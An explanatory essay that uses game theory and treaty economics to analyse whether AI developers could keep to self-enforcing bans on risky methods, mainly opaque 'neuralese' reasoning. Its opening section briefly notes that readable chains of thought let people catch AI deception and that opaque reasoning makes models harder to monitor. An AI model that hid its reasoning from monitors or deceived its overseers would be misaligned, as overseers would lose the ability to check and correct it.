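# Self-Enforcing Restraint on Risky AI Methods When No Developer Knows Whether It Would Gain

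## The decision each developer faces

Companies that build advanced AI choose among many methods, including architectures, training techniques and ways of having a model work through a problem. Some methods may make a system both more capable and more dangerous, and part of the danger may fall on firms and people who never used them. One possible response is self-enforcing restraint, in which all developers forgo such a method without a regulator or inspector to enforce the rule. Each developer complies because it expects to do worse if it uses the method while the others forgo it.

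A risky AI method may raise the profits of the developer that adopts it and take customers and standing from that developer's rivals, but it also adds to a danger that every developer shares. Economists have begun to model AI competition in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each earn more as their own technology advances and less as the rival's does, while every advance at the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. The firms in that model know what further development would earn, but a developer considering an untried method often does not. The method may fail in training, use more computing than it saves, or work well on small models but poorly on large ones. A developer that cannot tell whether it would gain has less to give up by accepting a rule against the method, but it also has a good reason to find out before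 accepting one.

The main real instance is opaque reasoning. Today's leading models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and reading them back. They need this text because a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, and people can read it to catch attempts at deception. Opaque reasoning, often called neuralese, keeps the intermediate steps as internal numbers that people cannot read. Recurrent depth, an architecture that moves in this direction, passes a model's internal state through some of its layers several times before the model writes the next word. Developers hope it will improve efficiency, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes them as giving up a readable chain in exchange. The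 size of the gain remains unclear. In September 2026, amid a dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, the essay *What is neuralese?* called the benefits theoretical and undemonstrated. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without readable text, and predicted that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Even with this evidence of a gain in one ability, a developer would still have to guess whether the finished product would earn more, and researchers are still working out how to measure opaque reasoning, as in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

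### Unknown and private payoffs

A payoff is a number expressing what a developer gains or loses from an outcome. A payoff is unknown if the developer itself does not yet know whether the method would work for it, and private if the developer knows but its rivals do not. Discussions of AI races tend to confuse the two. Game theorists call what only one player knows about its own payoffs that player's type.

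Suppose neither of two companies has tried a method, and both put its chance of success at one half. Then one of them spends a summer training a small model with it and tells nobody the result. The other company still puts the odds at one half, but the first can now base its choice on what it found. By accepting a rule against the method, it would give up almost nothing if the trial went badly, but a known advantage if the trial went well. If the rival suspects a trial, it must also wonder whether an offer to sign a rule means the trial failed, since a company whose trial failed would be glad to make one.

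Private testing can let a developer learn whether it would gain from a method without telling its rivals or visibly breaking a rule. AI companies already keep some of their capabilities in-house for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that may slow down or race. In the model, mutual slowing is harder to sustain when internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A ban on releasing products that use a method leaves developers free to learn in private whether they would gain. A ban that also covers experiments would keep everyone ignorant for longer, but rivals would find it harder to see whether anyone had broken it. A test seldom tells a developer for certain whether it would gain. A good result on a small model might raise its estimate of the chance from one half to nine in ten, leaving it still unsure but better informed than its rivals.

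*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a popular argument for restraint: nobody can say in advance which state would win a race to advanced AI, so all states prefer coordinated restraint to uncertain winners and certain risks. This conclusion does not follow from uncertainty alone, because an even chance of winning can be worth more than restraint if the prize is large enough relative to the shared risk. The premise also fails once one party has run a private test and got a favourable result.

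### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game as consisting of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs from each combination of strategies. Here the players are two developers, A and B, and each can restrain itself or use the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the usual letters for the four possible payoffs. R, the reward, goes to each player if both restrain themselves. T, the temptation, goes to a player that uses the method alone, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player that restrains itself alone. P, the punishment, goes to each if both use the method. The order of these payoffs alone determines which game the developers are in.

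The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which T > R > P > S. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A uses** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 2 by using the method and 0 by holding back. If B uses it, A gets −2 by using it too and −3 by holding back. Using the method is therefore a dominant strategy for A, its best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, which is also how *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines a stable outcome. The only equilibrium here is the outcome in which both use the method and lose 2 each, although both would prefer to hold back together and lose nothing. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, give a military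 example in which two rival states would both be better off with a limit on autonomous weapons than with an arms race, but each is tempted to build the weapons anyway.

Changing only the temptation, from 2 to −1, produces a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone.

| | B restrains | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
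| **A uses** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by using the method if B uses it, so neither strategy is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual use are both equilibria (in a third, each developer tosses a coin). Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but each may doubt that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is −3(1 − q) from holding back and −q − 2(1 − q) from using the method. With these numbers, holding back is better for A only if q exceeds one half, and the same threshold applies to B's belief about A.

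Deadlock arises if, starting again from the prisoner's dilemma, mutual use pays 1 to each developer instead of −2.

| | B restrains | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A uses** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Using the method is again the dominant choice, but here both developers prefer mutual use to mutual restraint. Neither has a reason to want a rule, even if the public wants one. An experimental race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has this order of payoffs within each round. Two companies earn 2.0 each if both develop unsafely and 1.0 each if both develop safely. The danger comes later, as a risk of a setback that affects only the winner. Someone who looked only at one round's earnings would see a deadlock and might misjudge the race as a whole.

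Payoffs determine which of these games the developers are in, and verbal descriptions of an "AI race" rarely specify them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives one answer in its headline. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes that answer with a small model of a race to build superintelligence. If neither side builds, both get 0. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and if the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability p, both sides get −D. A side that builds alone then expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is positive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, only if p is below W/(W + D). Above that point the game becomes a stag hunt. If a developer thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10 percent. The result depends on a loss of control hurting both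 sides equally and totally, which is a strong assumption to make about any single training method. But *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar division in a different way. When risk is low relative to profit, its firms keep developing whatever the rival does, and when risk is high they want to stop if the rival stops too.

Cobben and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they used a language model to help sort catalogued AI risks into six standard games. On average, each of the 604 risks that involved several parties with interacting choices fitted three of the games. They had told the model to be inclusive, which raises the average.

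### Supporting a rule and keeping it

In a single choice with known payoffs, a developer would support a common rule against the method if it does better when everyone holds back (R) than when nobody does (P). It would keep the rule if, given that its rival holds back, it does better by also holding back (R) than by using the method (T). Both developers would support and keep the rule in a stag hunt, do neither in a deadlock, and support the rule but break it in a prisoner's dilemma.

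When AI executives discuss restraint publicly, they mostly say whether they would support it. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Executives can also support limits before anyone has specified them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, so developers did not yet have a rule to follow.

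According to the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party to an agreement that nobody enforces stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a 1987 chapter of the same title, Telser adds that the parties themselves judge whether someone has broken the terms, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach.

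External monitoring means that a body other than the developers, such as an inspectorate or an auditor, checks on them. A self-enforcing rule does without it, but developers may still watch one another through product releases, published research, staff who change employers and leaks to the press. This information is patchy and usually late. The detection lag is the delay between a breach, or a decision to stop, and the moment rivals learn of it.

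How much rivals need to see of each other's conduct depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a developer that trusts the other to hold back has no reason to cheat, even in secret, and observation helps build that trust. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, developers are tempted to cheat, and the risk of discovery deters them because a developer that cheats in secret doesn't lose the other's cooperation.

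Competition law also gives developers a reason to care what form restraint takes. Lawfare points out that a lab that decides on its own to pause raises little antitrust concern, because proving unlawful coordination requires an agreement. It adds that the legal risk of a scheme varies with how much commitment it demands. A self-enforcing rule can still carry antitrust risk, because rivals who agree on a rule have made an agreement, whether or not anyone enforces it.

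### A running example

The theories can be compared in one small example. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real company or method. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to use a method without seeing the other's choice. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, so they value an even chance of 10 or nothing the same as a certain 5. The method works for each developer with probability one half, independently of whether it works for the other. If neither uses it, both get 0. The table shows how A's choice affects each developer's payoff. B's choice has the same effects with the roles reversed.

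| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the method, whether or not it works | −3 | −3 |
| and it works | +10 | −8 |
| and it does not work | −2 | 0 |
| A restrains itself | 0 | 0 |

Each developer's payoff is the sum of these effects. If only A uses the method and it works, A gets 10 − 3 = 7 and B gets −8 − 3 = −11. If both use it, and it works for A but fails for B, each bears the shared harm of 3 twice, so A gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 and B gets −2 − 8 − 3 − 3 = −16.

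Because the developers are risk-neutral, the shared harm of 3 can represent a steady loss or a rare disaster, such as a 1 percent chance of losing 300. The assumption that developers succeed independently is harder to justify, because real developers train similar systems on similar hardware, and a method that works for one probably works for others.

The example has two versions. In the version with unknown payoffs, each developer must choose while its own chance of success is still one half. In the version with private payoffs, each developer has already run a free, conclusive test in secret, without adding to the shared harm. It therefore knows whether the method would bring it a gain of 10 or a loss of 2, but it still puts its rival's chance of success at one half.

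## Models of support for a rule before anyone knows who gains

Two developers may find it easier to agree to ban a method before either has tried it than after they know how their trials went. Political economists have made this argument about constitutions since the 1960s, and environmental economists have built it into models of treaties. In other models, not knowing who will gain makes agreement harder, and people reject a change that most of them would later have welcomed.

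### The veil of uncertainty

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) asks how individuals would choose a constitution if everyone had to consent to it. Anyone who expected to lose would refuse, but a constitution governs a long run of decisions that nobody can foresee. Someone choosing whether new taxes should need a simple majority or two-thirds cannot tell whether they will one day want to pass a tax or stop one, so self-interest leads them to give weight to every position they might end up in. The book's foreword describes such a choice as "devoid of direct self-interest".

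Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan coined the phrase "veil of uncertainty" for this condition in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's similar veil of ignorance. Rawls imagined people who do not know their own place in society. People behind a veil of uncertainty, such as developers with unknown payoffs, know who they are but find it hard to predict how a rule will affect them over time.

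The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international regimes, the sets of rules by which states manage a shared problem such as a fishery or polluted air. In his model of institutional bargaining in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), states that don't know the full range of possible payoffs look for terms they can all accept. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) adds that such bargainers can try to enlarge the total gain as well as divide it.

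The analogy with a constitution is weak in one respect: a constitution's effects stay hard to predict because it covers many future decisions, while a ban on one training method covers only one, and a few months of testing may show who would gain from it. Brennan and Buchanan's chapter *Rules and Justice* offers a reason to keep a rule even then, because it defines just conduct as behaviour that does not violate rules to which one has consented. By that definition, a developer that signed early would have a moral reason to comply later, though not a financial one.

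Some scholars of international cooperation doubt that uncertainty helps. *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad 2005) cites two of them. Richard Cooper concluded from a century of public health agreements that states seldom cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain but the costs are known. Keisuke Iida used a simple game to argue that states unsure of their own payoffs would cooperate less. Fisheries provide another counterexample. After coastal states gained control of the waters up to 200 miles from shore, they had to decide who at home could fish there. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002), which compares Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, attributes much of the poor record that followed to fights over shares, and argues that early uncertainty made those fights worse. A reviewer of that article suggested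 that the veil might work differently where parties have established interests to defend, as AI developers do.

### Treaties signed before and after learning

In economic models of environmental treaties, countries usually decide whether to join and then how much pollution to cut. Members choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider considers only its own. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. The models assume that members make the cuts they agreed to, whereas a self-enforcing ban among developers would also have to give members reason to comply.

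Na and Shin (1998) built the best-known model of how uncertainty about who gains affects support for a treaty. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) sets out the model's assumptions and extends it. In Na and Shin's model, three countries have the same costs of cutting pollution but benefit by different amounts from the total cut. They know that the benefits will differ, but not which country will get which. All three join the treaty if they negotiate before finding out, but at most two join if they find out first.

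A numerical case shows why. Let country *i* receive *b* times the total cut, where *b* is 1 for one country, 2 for another and 3 for the third, and let each pay half the square of its own cut. A country acting alone cuts by its own *b*. In a treaty of all three, each cuts by the sum of the three benefits, which is 6, so the total is 18. Once the countries know their benefits, they face these payoffs:

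| Country's benefit per unit | Payoff if it stays in the full treaty | Payoff if it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country that benefits least leaves, because it can enjoy the others' cuts without making deep cuts itself. With these numbers no pair of countries forms a stable treaty either, so cooperation collapses and the three payoffs sum to 29 instead of 54. Before learning, each country expects a benefit of 2 and a payoff of 18 whether it stays or leaves. It stays only because the model assumes that indifferent countries join.

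That tie appears whenever three identical countries play this game. With four identical countries, the full treaty fails even behind the veil, because each country would do better outside it. Finus and Pintassilgo warn that the full treaty may not form once there are more than three countries. Na and Shin's result shows that learning can break up an agreement, but it gives little reason to expect ignorance to hold a large group together.

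It also matters whether countries are uncertain only when they sign or also when they act. Finus and Pintassilgo consider partial learning, in which countries join under uncertainty but discover their benefits before choosing their cuts. In the three-country case, staying in the agreement still has an expected payoff of 18, while leaving now has an expected payoff of 17, the average of 10.5, 18 and 22.5. All three therefore join without needing a tie-break. Once the benefits are known, the country with the smallest benefit would gain 10.5 by leaving, so partial learning works here only because the model does not let members leave at that point.

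The results so far concern uncertainty about who gains. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes this distributional uncertainty from systematic uncertainty about how much everyone gains. Suppose the three countries have the same benefit, which is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Learning its value does not create a conflict between them. The full treaty survives by the same tie as before, and each country's expected payoff rises from 18 to 21 because members can match their cuts to the benefit. Finus and Pintassilgo also find that the case against learning needs qualifying when the uncertainty concerns the size of the gains.

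They reach a similar conclusion when countries can pay one another. In the table, the amounts each of the three countries would get by leaving alone add up to 51, while the full treaty yields 54 in total. The country with the largest benefit can give 12 to the one with the smallest, and both then do better by staying. Three identical countries have no such surplus to share, which fits Finus and Pintassilgo's finding that differences between countries help cooperation once transfers are possible. Payments between AI developers would be harder to arrange, because any developer could seek one by claiming that its secret trial had succeeded.

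Kolstad's 2005 article measures how hard an agreement is to reach by the size of the payment it requires. In its model, two countries' benefits are drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. If both have a cost parameter of 1, moving from separate action to the joint plan changes a country's payoff by the square of its own benefit minus half the square of the other's. This change is positive on average, so both countries accept the plan without payment before they learn their benefits. After they learn them, a country loses from the plan if the other's benefit is more than about 1.4 times its own, which is true for one of the two in roughly seven cases out of ten.

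Kolstad concludes that the prospect of learning is a reason to agree sooner. A single decision-maker may have reason to wait for better information, but several parties who wait may no longer be able to agree. The model leaves out agreements whose terms depend on what the parties discover. Such agreements would remove much of the difficulty. The veil also does not hide differences the parties already know about. In the model, a country that can cut pollution at less than half the other's cost needs a payment even before learning, because the joint plan assigns it most of the work. The results of an earlier two-country model of acid rain, in Helm's *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty* (1998), also favoured uncertainty, although Kolstad found it unclear how the veil produced them.

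Members can also strengthen a treaty because of what they learn after signing it. Levy and colleagues point to the agreements on the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic, which all began with grossly inadequate rules that members tightened as they learned more about the problem.

### When ignorance blocks a change

In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Fernandez and Rodrik asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would raise total income. In their example, 40 percent of people work in a sector that a reform would certainly help, and 60 percent work in a sector that it would hurt. A third of the people in the second sector would move to the first and gain, but nobody knows who they are. Each gainer gets 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. Counting those who move, 60 percent of the population would gain, so a majority would support the reform if everyone knew their own fate.

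Before the reform, however, each person in the threatened sector has one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two in three of losing 0.2, an average loss of about 0.067. They all therefore vote no, and since they make up 60 percent of the electorate, the reform fails. It fails even though nobody is irrational or averse to risk, and everybody knows that a majority would approve of the result.

Voters who don't know who will gain can also pass a reform that most of them will regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's other example, the threatened sector holds 90 percent of the population. Of the whole population, 70 percent would each lose 0.067 and 30 percent would each gain 0.3. Someone in the threatened sector now expects an average gain of 0.015, so the reform passes, even though it leaves 70 percent of voters worse off.

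Wrongly passing a reform is a shorter-lived mistake than wrongly rejecting one. People see how they fare under a reform that passes and can repeal it, but they learn nothing from rejecting one, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik call this a bias towards the status quo. The bias can be stronger when people expect a later vote to reverse a reform, because they may see no point in paying the cost of adapting to it and so oppose it from the start. Fernandez and Rodrik's historical evidence comes from trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed reforms that business opposed and later defended. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, since business may have changed its mind for other reasons.

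*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment in the *American Economic Review* on an earlier article of the same title, argues that reforms may last longer than the original model implies, because a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, they vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it had they known from the start how it would affect them. AI developers could behave the same way after a ban. A company that had spent two years improving models with readable reasoning would have less to gain from switching to an opaque method.

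People who do not know whether they will gain or lose from a rule judge it by its average payoff. This uncertainty helps the rule when the average is positive but the people whose consent is needed would turn out to lose, like the country with the smallest benefit in the treaty example. It hinders the rule when the average is negative but the deciding group would turn out to gain, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's first example.

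In a race for a very large prize, developers could all reject a ban that most of them would later support. Suppose that ten developers can use a method from which one of them will gain 100 and each of the others will lose 8. Before anyone knows who will win, each developer expects to gain 2.8 on average if the race goes ahead, so all ten reject a ban. Once the winner is known, the other nine would vote for one.

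However, nine votes out of ten would not be enough if the developer that gained could ignore the result. A self-enforcing ban needs the consent of every developer able to undermine it, which removes much of the obstacle Fernandez and Rodrik describe. If developers start with equal prospects and are uncertain only about who will gain, a ban they would all accept afterwards must benefit each of them on average, so they would all accept it beforehand too. Uncertainty about the size of the gain can still block a ban. Suppose a method has a 90 percent chance of making every developer gain 2 and a 10 percent chance of making every developer lose 10. Each expects to gain 0.8 from using it and so refuses a ban, although all of them would want one if the losses occurred.

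### The running example before and after private tests

In the version of the running example with unknown payoffs, a developer that uses the method gains 10 or loses 2, an average of 4, and bears 3 of shared harm, so it expects to gain 1. Its rival loses an average of 4 from competition and 3 from the shared harm, or 7 in all. These effects add up, so the game looks like this:

| | B restrains | B uses |
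|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| **A uses** | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

Each developer's expected payoff is 6 higher under a ban than if both use the method. But each can raise its expected payoff by 1 by using the method, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about who would gain therefore gives both developers a reason to sign the ban but not to keep it. Risk aversion would strengthen their preference for the ban over mutual use, because the ban brings a certain 0 while mutual use could bring anything from −16 to 4. Fernandez and Rodrik note that risk aversion can increase opposition to a large reform, but the reform in their case is a gamble, unlike the ban.

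In the version with private payoffs each developer tests the method first. Using it then brings 7 after a success and −5 after a failure, so without a rule each developer uses it only after a success. The four possible results are equally likely:

| Test results | A's payoff without a rule | B's payoff without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Works for both | −4 | −4 |
| Works only for A | 7 | −11 |
| Works only for B | −11 | 7 |
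| Works for neither | 0 | 0 |

Each developer's average is −2. Testing spares both the loss from using a method that doesn't work, so having no rule does less harm than it would without tests. Before the tests, a ban is still worth 2 to each developer, and both would sign one even if they knew tests were coming.

The developers' interests diverge after the tests, when each knows only its own result. Without a ban, a developer whose test succeeded gets 7 if the rival's test failed and −4 if the rival's also succeeded, an average of 1.5, so it no longer favours the ban. A developer whose test failed gets −11 or 0, an average of −5.5, so it favours the ban more strongly than before. If both must sign, they agree only when both tests have failed, and then neither would have used the method anyway. In this example, a ban proposed after secret testing would therefore achieve nothing, although the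 same ban would have been worth 2 to each developer a few months earlier, before the tests.

Publishing the results would recover part of this loss. If both developers knew that the method worked for both, each would expect −4 without a rule, and they would again agree on a ban. They would still disagree if only one had succeeded, which happens half the time. The successful developer would need a payment of 7 to accept the ban, and its rival would rather pay that than lose 11. Kolstad's measure of difficulty therefore rises from zero before the tests to an expected payment of 3.5 after them.

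Secret testing also threatens a ban that both developers have already signed. If the rival complies, a developer gains an average of 1 by using the method untested. If the developer instead tests first and uses the method only after a success, it gains 7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.5. A signatory therefore has a reason to test in private even if it has not decided to break the ban, and a successful test raises its expected gain from breaking it from 1 to 7. Whether the threat of later retaliation could outweigh that gain depends on how often the developers face the same choice and how soon they discover a breach.

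A ban that covers only released products can therefore lose support as developers whose tests succeed come to want repeal. If the ban also covers experiments, Fernandez and Rodrik's status quo bias helps preserve it. This protection is incomplete because academics and companies outside the agreement may run the same experiments and publish the results.

### Unequal odds and linked success

Real developers rarely start with equal prospects. One may have better engineers for a given method, or more computing power. In the running example, using the method untested is worthwhile only if a developer thinks its chance of success is above 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. Suppose that A's chance remains one half but B's falls to 40 percent, and that neither can test. B would no longer use the method even without a ban. A opposes the ban because it can expect to gain 1 by using the method alone. B would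 expect to lose 7 in that case, so it strongly supports the ban.

A small drop in B's prospects has turned A from a supporter of the ban into an opponent. A supported the ban because it restrained B, but if B would hold back anyway, A gets nothing in return for its own restraint. A leading developer may therefore be more willing to accept limits when a competitor is close behind.

A developer that is likely to succeed with a method can still favour banning it if its rival would otherwise use it untested. Suppose a preliminary trial has raised A's estimate of its own chance of success to nine in ten, while B's estimate of its own chance remains one half and B would use the method without testing it. A expects to gain 5.8 from its own use and lose 7 from B's, a net loss of 1.2, so it favours a ban. If B instead runs a conclusive test and uses the method only after a success, A's expected loss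 from B falls to 5.5. A then expects a net gain of 0.3 and opposes the ban. Better testing by one developer can therefore weaken the other's support for a rule, even when the results stay secret.

The assumption that success at one developer is independent of success at the other is doubtful, and it matters even more. Suppose each developer's overall chance is still one half, but the method works for B with probability *r* if it works for A. After a successful test, A expects 7 − 11*r* without a rule. This is 1.5 when success is independent and *r* is one half, but it falls below zero once *r* exceeds 7/11, or about 64 percent. A developer that finds the method works then still favours the ban, because its rival has probably found the same.

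The two extremes correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty in the treaty models. When *r* is 0, the method works for exactly one developer, and they don't know which. The winner expects 7 and the loser expects −11, so their agreement breaks down once they learn who would win, as it does in Na and Shin's model. When *r* is 1, the method works for both or for neither, and the developers don't know how much harm they would do each other. Each expects −4 without a rule if the method works for both, and they lose nothing from a ban if it works for neither, so private testing never gives either developer a reason to refuse.

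A link between the developers' success does not make them keep the rule. In the untested version, it leaves the game unchanged because it does not affect either developer's average payoff. After tests have succeeded for both, each developer wants a ban but could still gain 7 by breaking it while the other complied.

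## Models of a single choice between restraint and use

In the running example, the temptation to break a ban that a rival keeps is worth 7 once a developer knows that the method works. This temptation shrinks as the shared danger grows, and past a certain point it disappears. Beyond that point, whether each developer still needs to trust the other depends on how much danger a second user adds.

### Harm that falls once

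Some methods do their full harm once a single developer uses them. For example, if a company releases a product that lets anyone copy a dangerous technique, a second company that adopts the technique may add little harm. In a variant of the running example that represents this case, the method works for both developers, and both know that it does. Using it still raises the user's payoff by 10 and lowers the rival's by 8, but each developer now bears the shared harm only once, whether one or both of them use the method. The table shows A's payoffs for two sizes of harm. B's are the same with the roles reversed.

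| | Harm of 6 | Harm of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| A uses, B restrains | 4 | −1 |
| Both use | −4 | −9 |
| A restrains, B uses | −14 | −19 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is 6, but it becomes a stag hunt when the harm is 11, because A then loses 1 by using the method alone.

In this stag hunt, if A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A expects −19(1 − q) from holding back and −q − 9(1 − q) from using the method. Holding back is better only if q exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. A needs less confidence in B when the harm is greater. Using the method always brings A 10, and it adds to the harm only if B would have held back, so holding back is better if q exceeds 10 divided by the harm. A must be more than 50 percent sure that B will hold back if the harm is 20, but only more than 10 percent sure if the harm is 100.

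If B is certain to use the method, the harm occurs whatever A does, so it does not affect A's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies mainly on this reasoning to explain the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economically important work. It argues that players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would hit all of them. This is right for a player whose rival is about to go ahead, but not for one whose rival would hold back, because that player's own choice then decides whether anyone runs the risk.

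A larger loss from being behind makes a ban more attractive without making it more tempting to break. A loses 8 when B uses the method, whether or not A uses it too, so the loss gives A no reason to follow. When both use the method, each gets 10 − 8 = 2 before the harm, so a harm below 2 leaves them in a deadlock. If the loss were only 3, they would be in a deadlock at any harm below 7. But if a developer can win back lost customers by matching its rival, matching has an extra benefit, and each developer needs more confidence in the other before it holds back.

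Ignorance about whether the method works can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An untested method brings its user 4 on average, so a harm above 4 is enough to deter a developer that trusts its rival. At a harm of 6, two developers who cannot test the method each hold back if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Once they learn that it works for both, the same harm leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Even before anyone knows whether the method works, a developer that can test it secretly has a reason to break the rule. If it uses the method only after a successful test, it expects to gain 2 at the expense of a rival that complies, since half the time it gets 10 − 6 = 4. For harms between 4 and 10, a rule can therefore be self-enforcing only while nobody can find out whether the method works. Above 10, even a successful test gives a developer no reason to break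 the rule if it trusts its rival to comply.

### Harm that grows with each user

Other dangers add up. If every system built with a method has its own small chance of causing a disaster, two systems carry nearly twice the risk of one. Suppose that each developer's use of the method harms both developers by 11. A then gains 10 from its own use but loses 11, whatever B does, so it abstains even though the method works and even if B uses it. Restraint is the dominant strategy for both developers, which makes this what game theorists call a harmony game. Neither needs a ban, trust in the other, or knowledge of what the other is doing.

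| Size of the harm | Harm falls once | Each user adds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 1 to 2 | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 to 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10 | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

Many dangers lie between these two cases. If a second user adds half as much harm as the first, the game is a stag hunt for harms between 10 and 20, and restraint is dominant above 20. Rare accidents are close to the additive case. If two systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 75 percent, so the second system adds half as much risk as the first.

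These comparisons include only the harm that the developer itself bears. If most of the damage falls on people outside the industry, a method could be worth using for the developer even if it does the public far more damage than the developer earns from it.

### Models of the race to advanced AI

In most formal models of this choice, the players are racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and they usually choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model from which most of the others start. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety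 level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the teams' enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster. With n teams and enmity e, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), and the teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, the safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. That chance would be 70 percent with five teams, or zero with two teams and half the enmity.

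Knowing about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 52 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities. When teams know only their own, the strongest possible team still chooses a safety level of 0.75, but every weaker team cuts safety further to make up for its weakness. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be better off not knowing. Their result does not apply directly to an untested method, because their teams learn how strong they are but not whether a shortcut works. Tests do show this in the running example, where they raised the average payoff from −6 to −2 when there was no rule.

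*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all firms equally. In their model, losing to a rival is also nearly as bad as a disaster when enmity is high, and equally bad at the maximum enmity of 1. Later models let a disaster be far worse than losing the race, which helps make a stag hunt possible.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose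 c.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c and otherwise a coordination game with the payoffs of a stag hunt, though the report's title names only one of the two. With invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 18, so the game changes when c passes 18. Because c is incurred only once even if both countries accelerate, the trust condition has the same form as before. If c is 24, a country should hold back only if it is more than 18/24, or 75 percent, sure that its rival will too. Deadlock is impossible here because two countries that both accelerate have the same chances as two that hold back, but also lose c.

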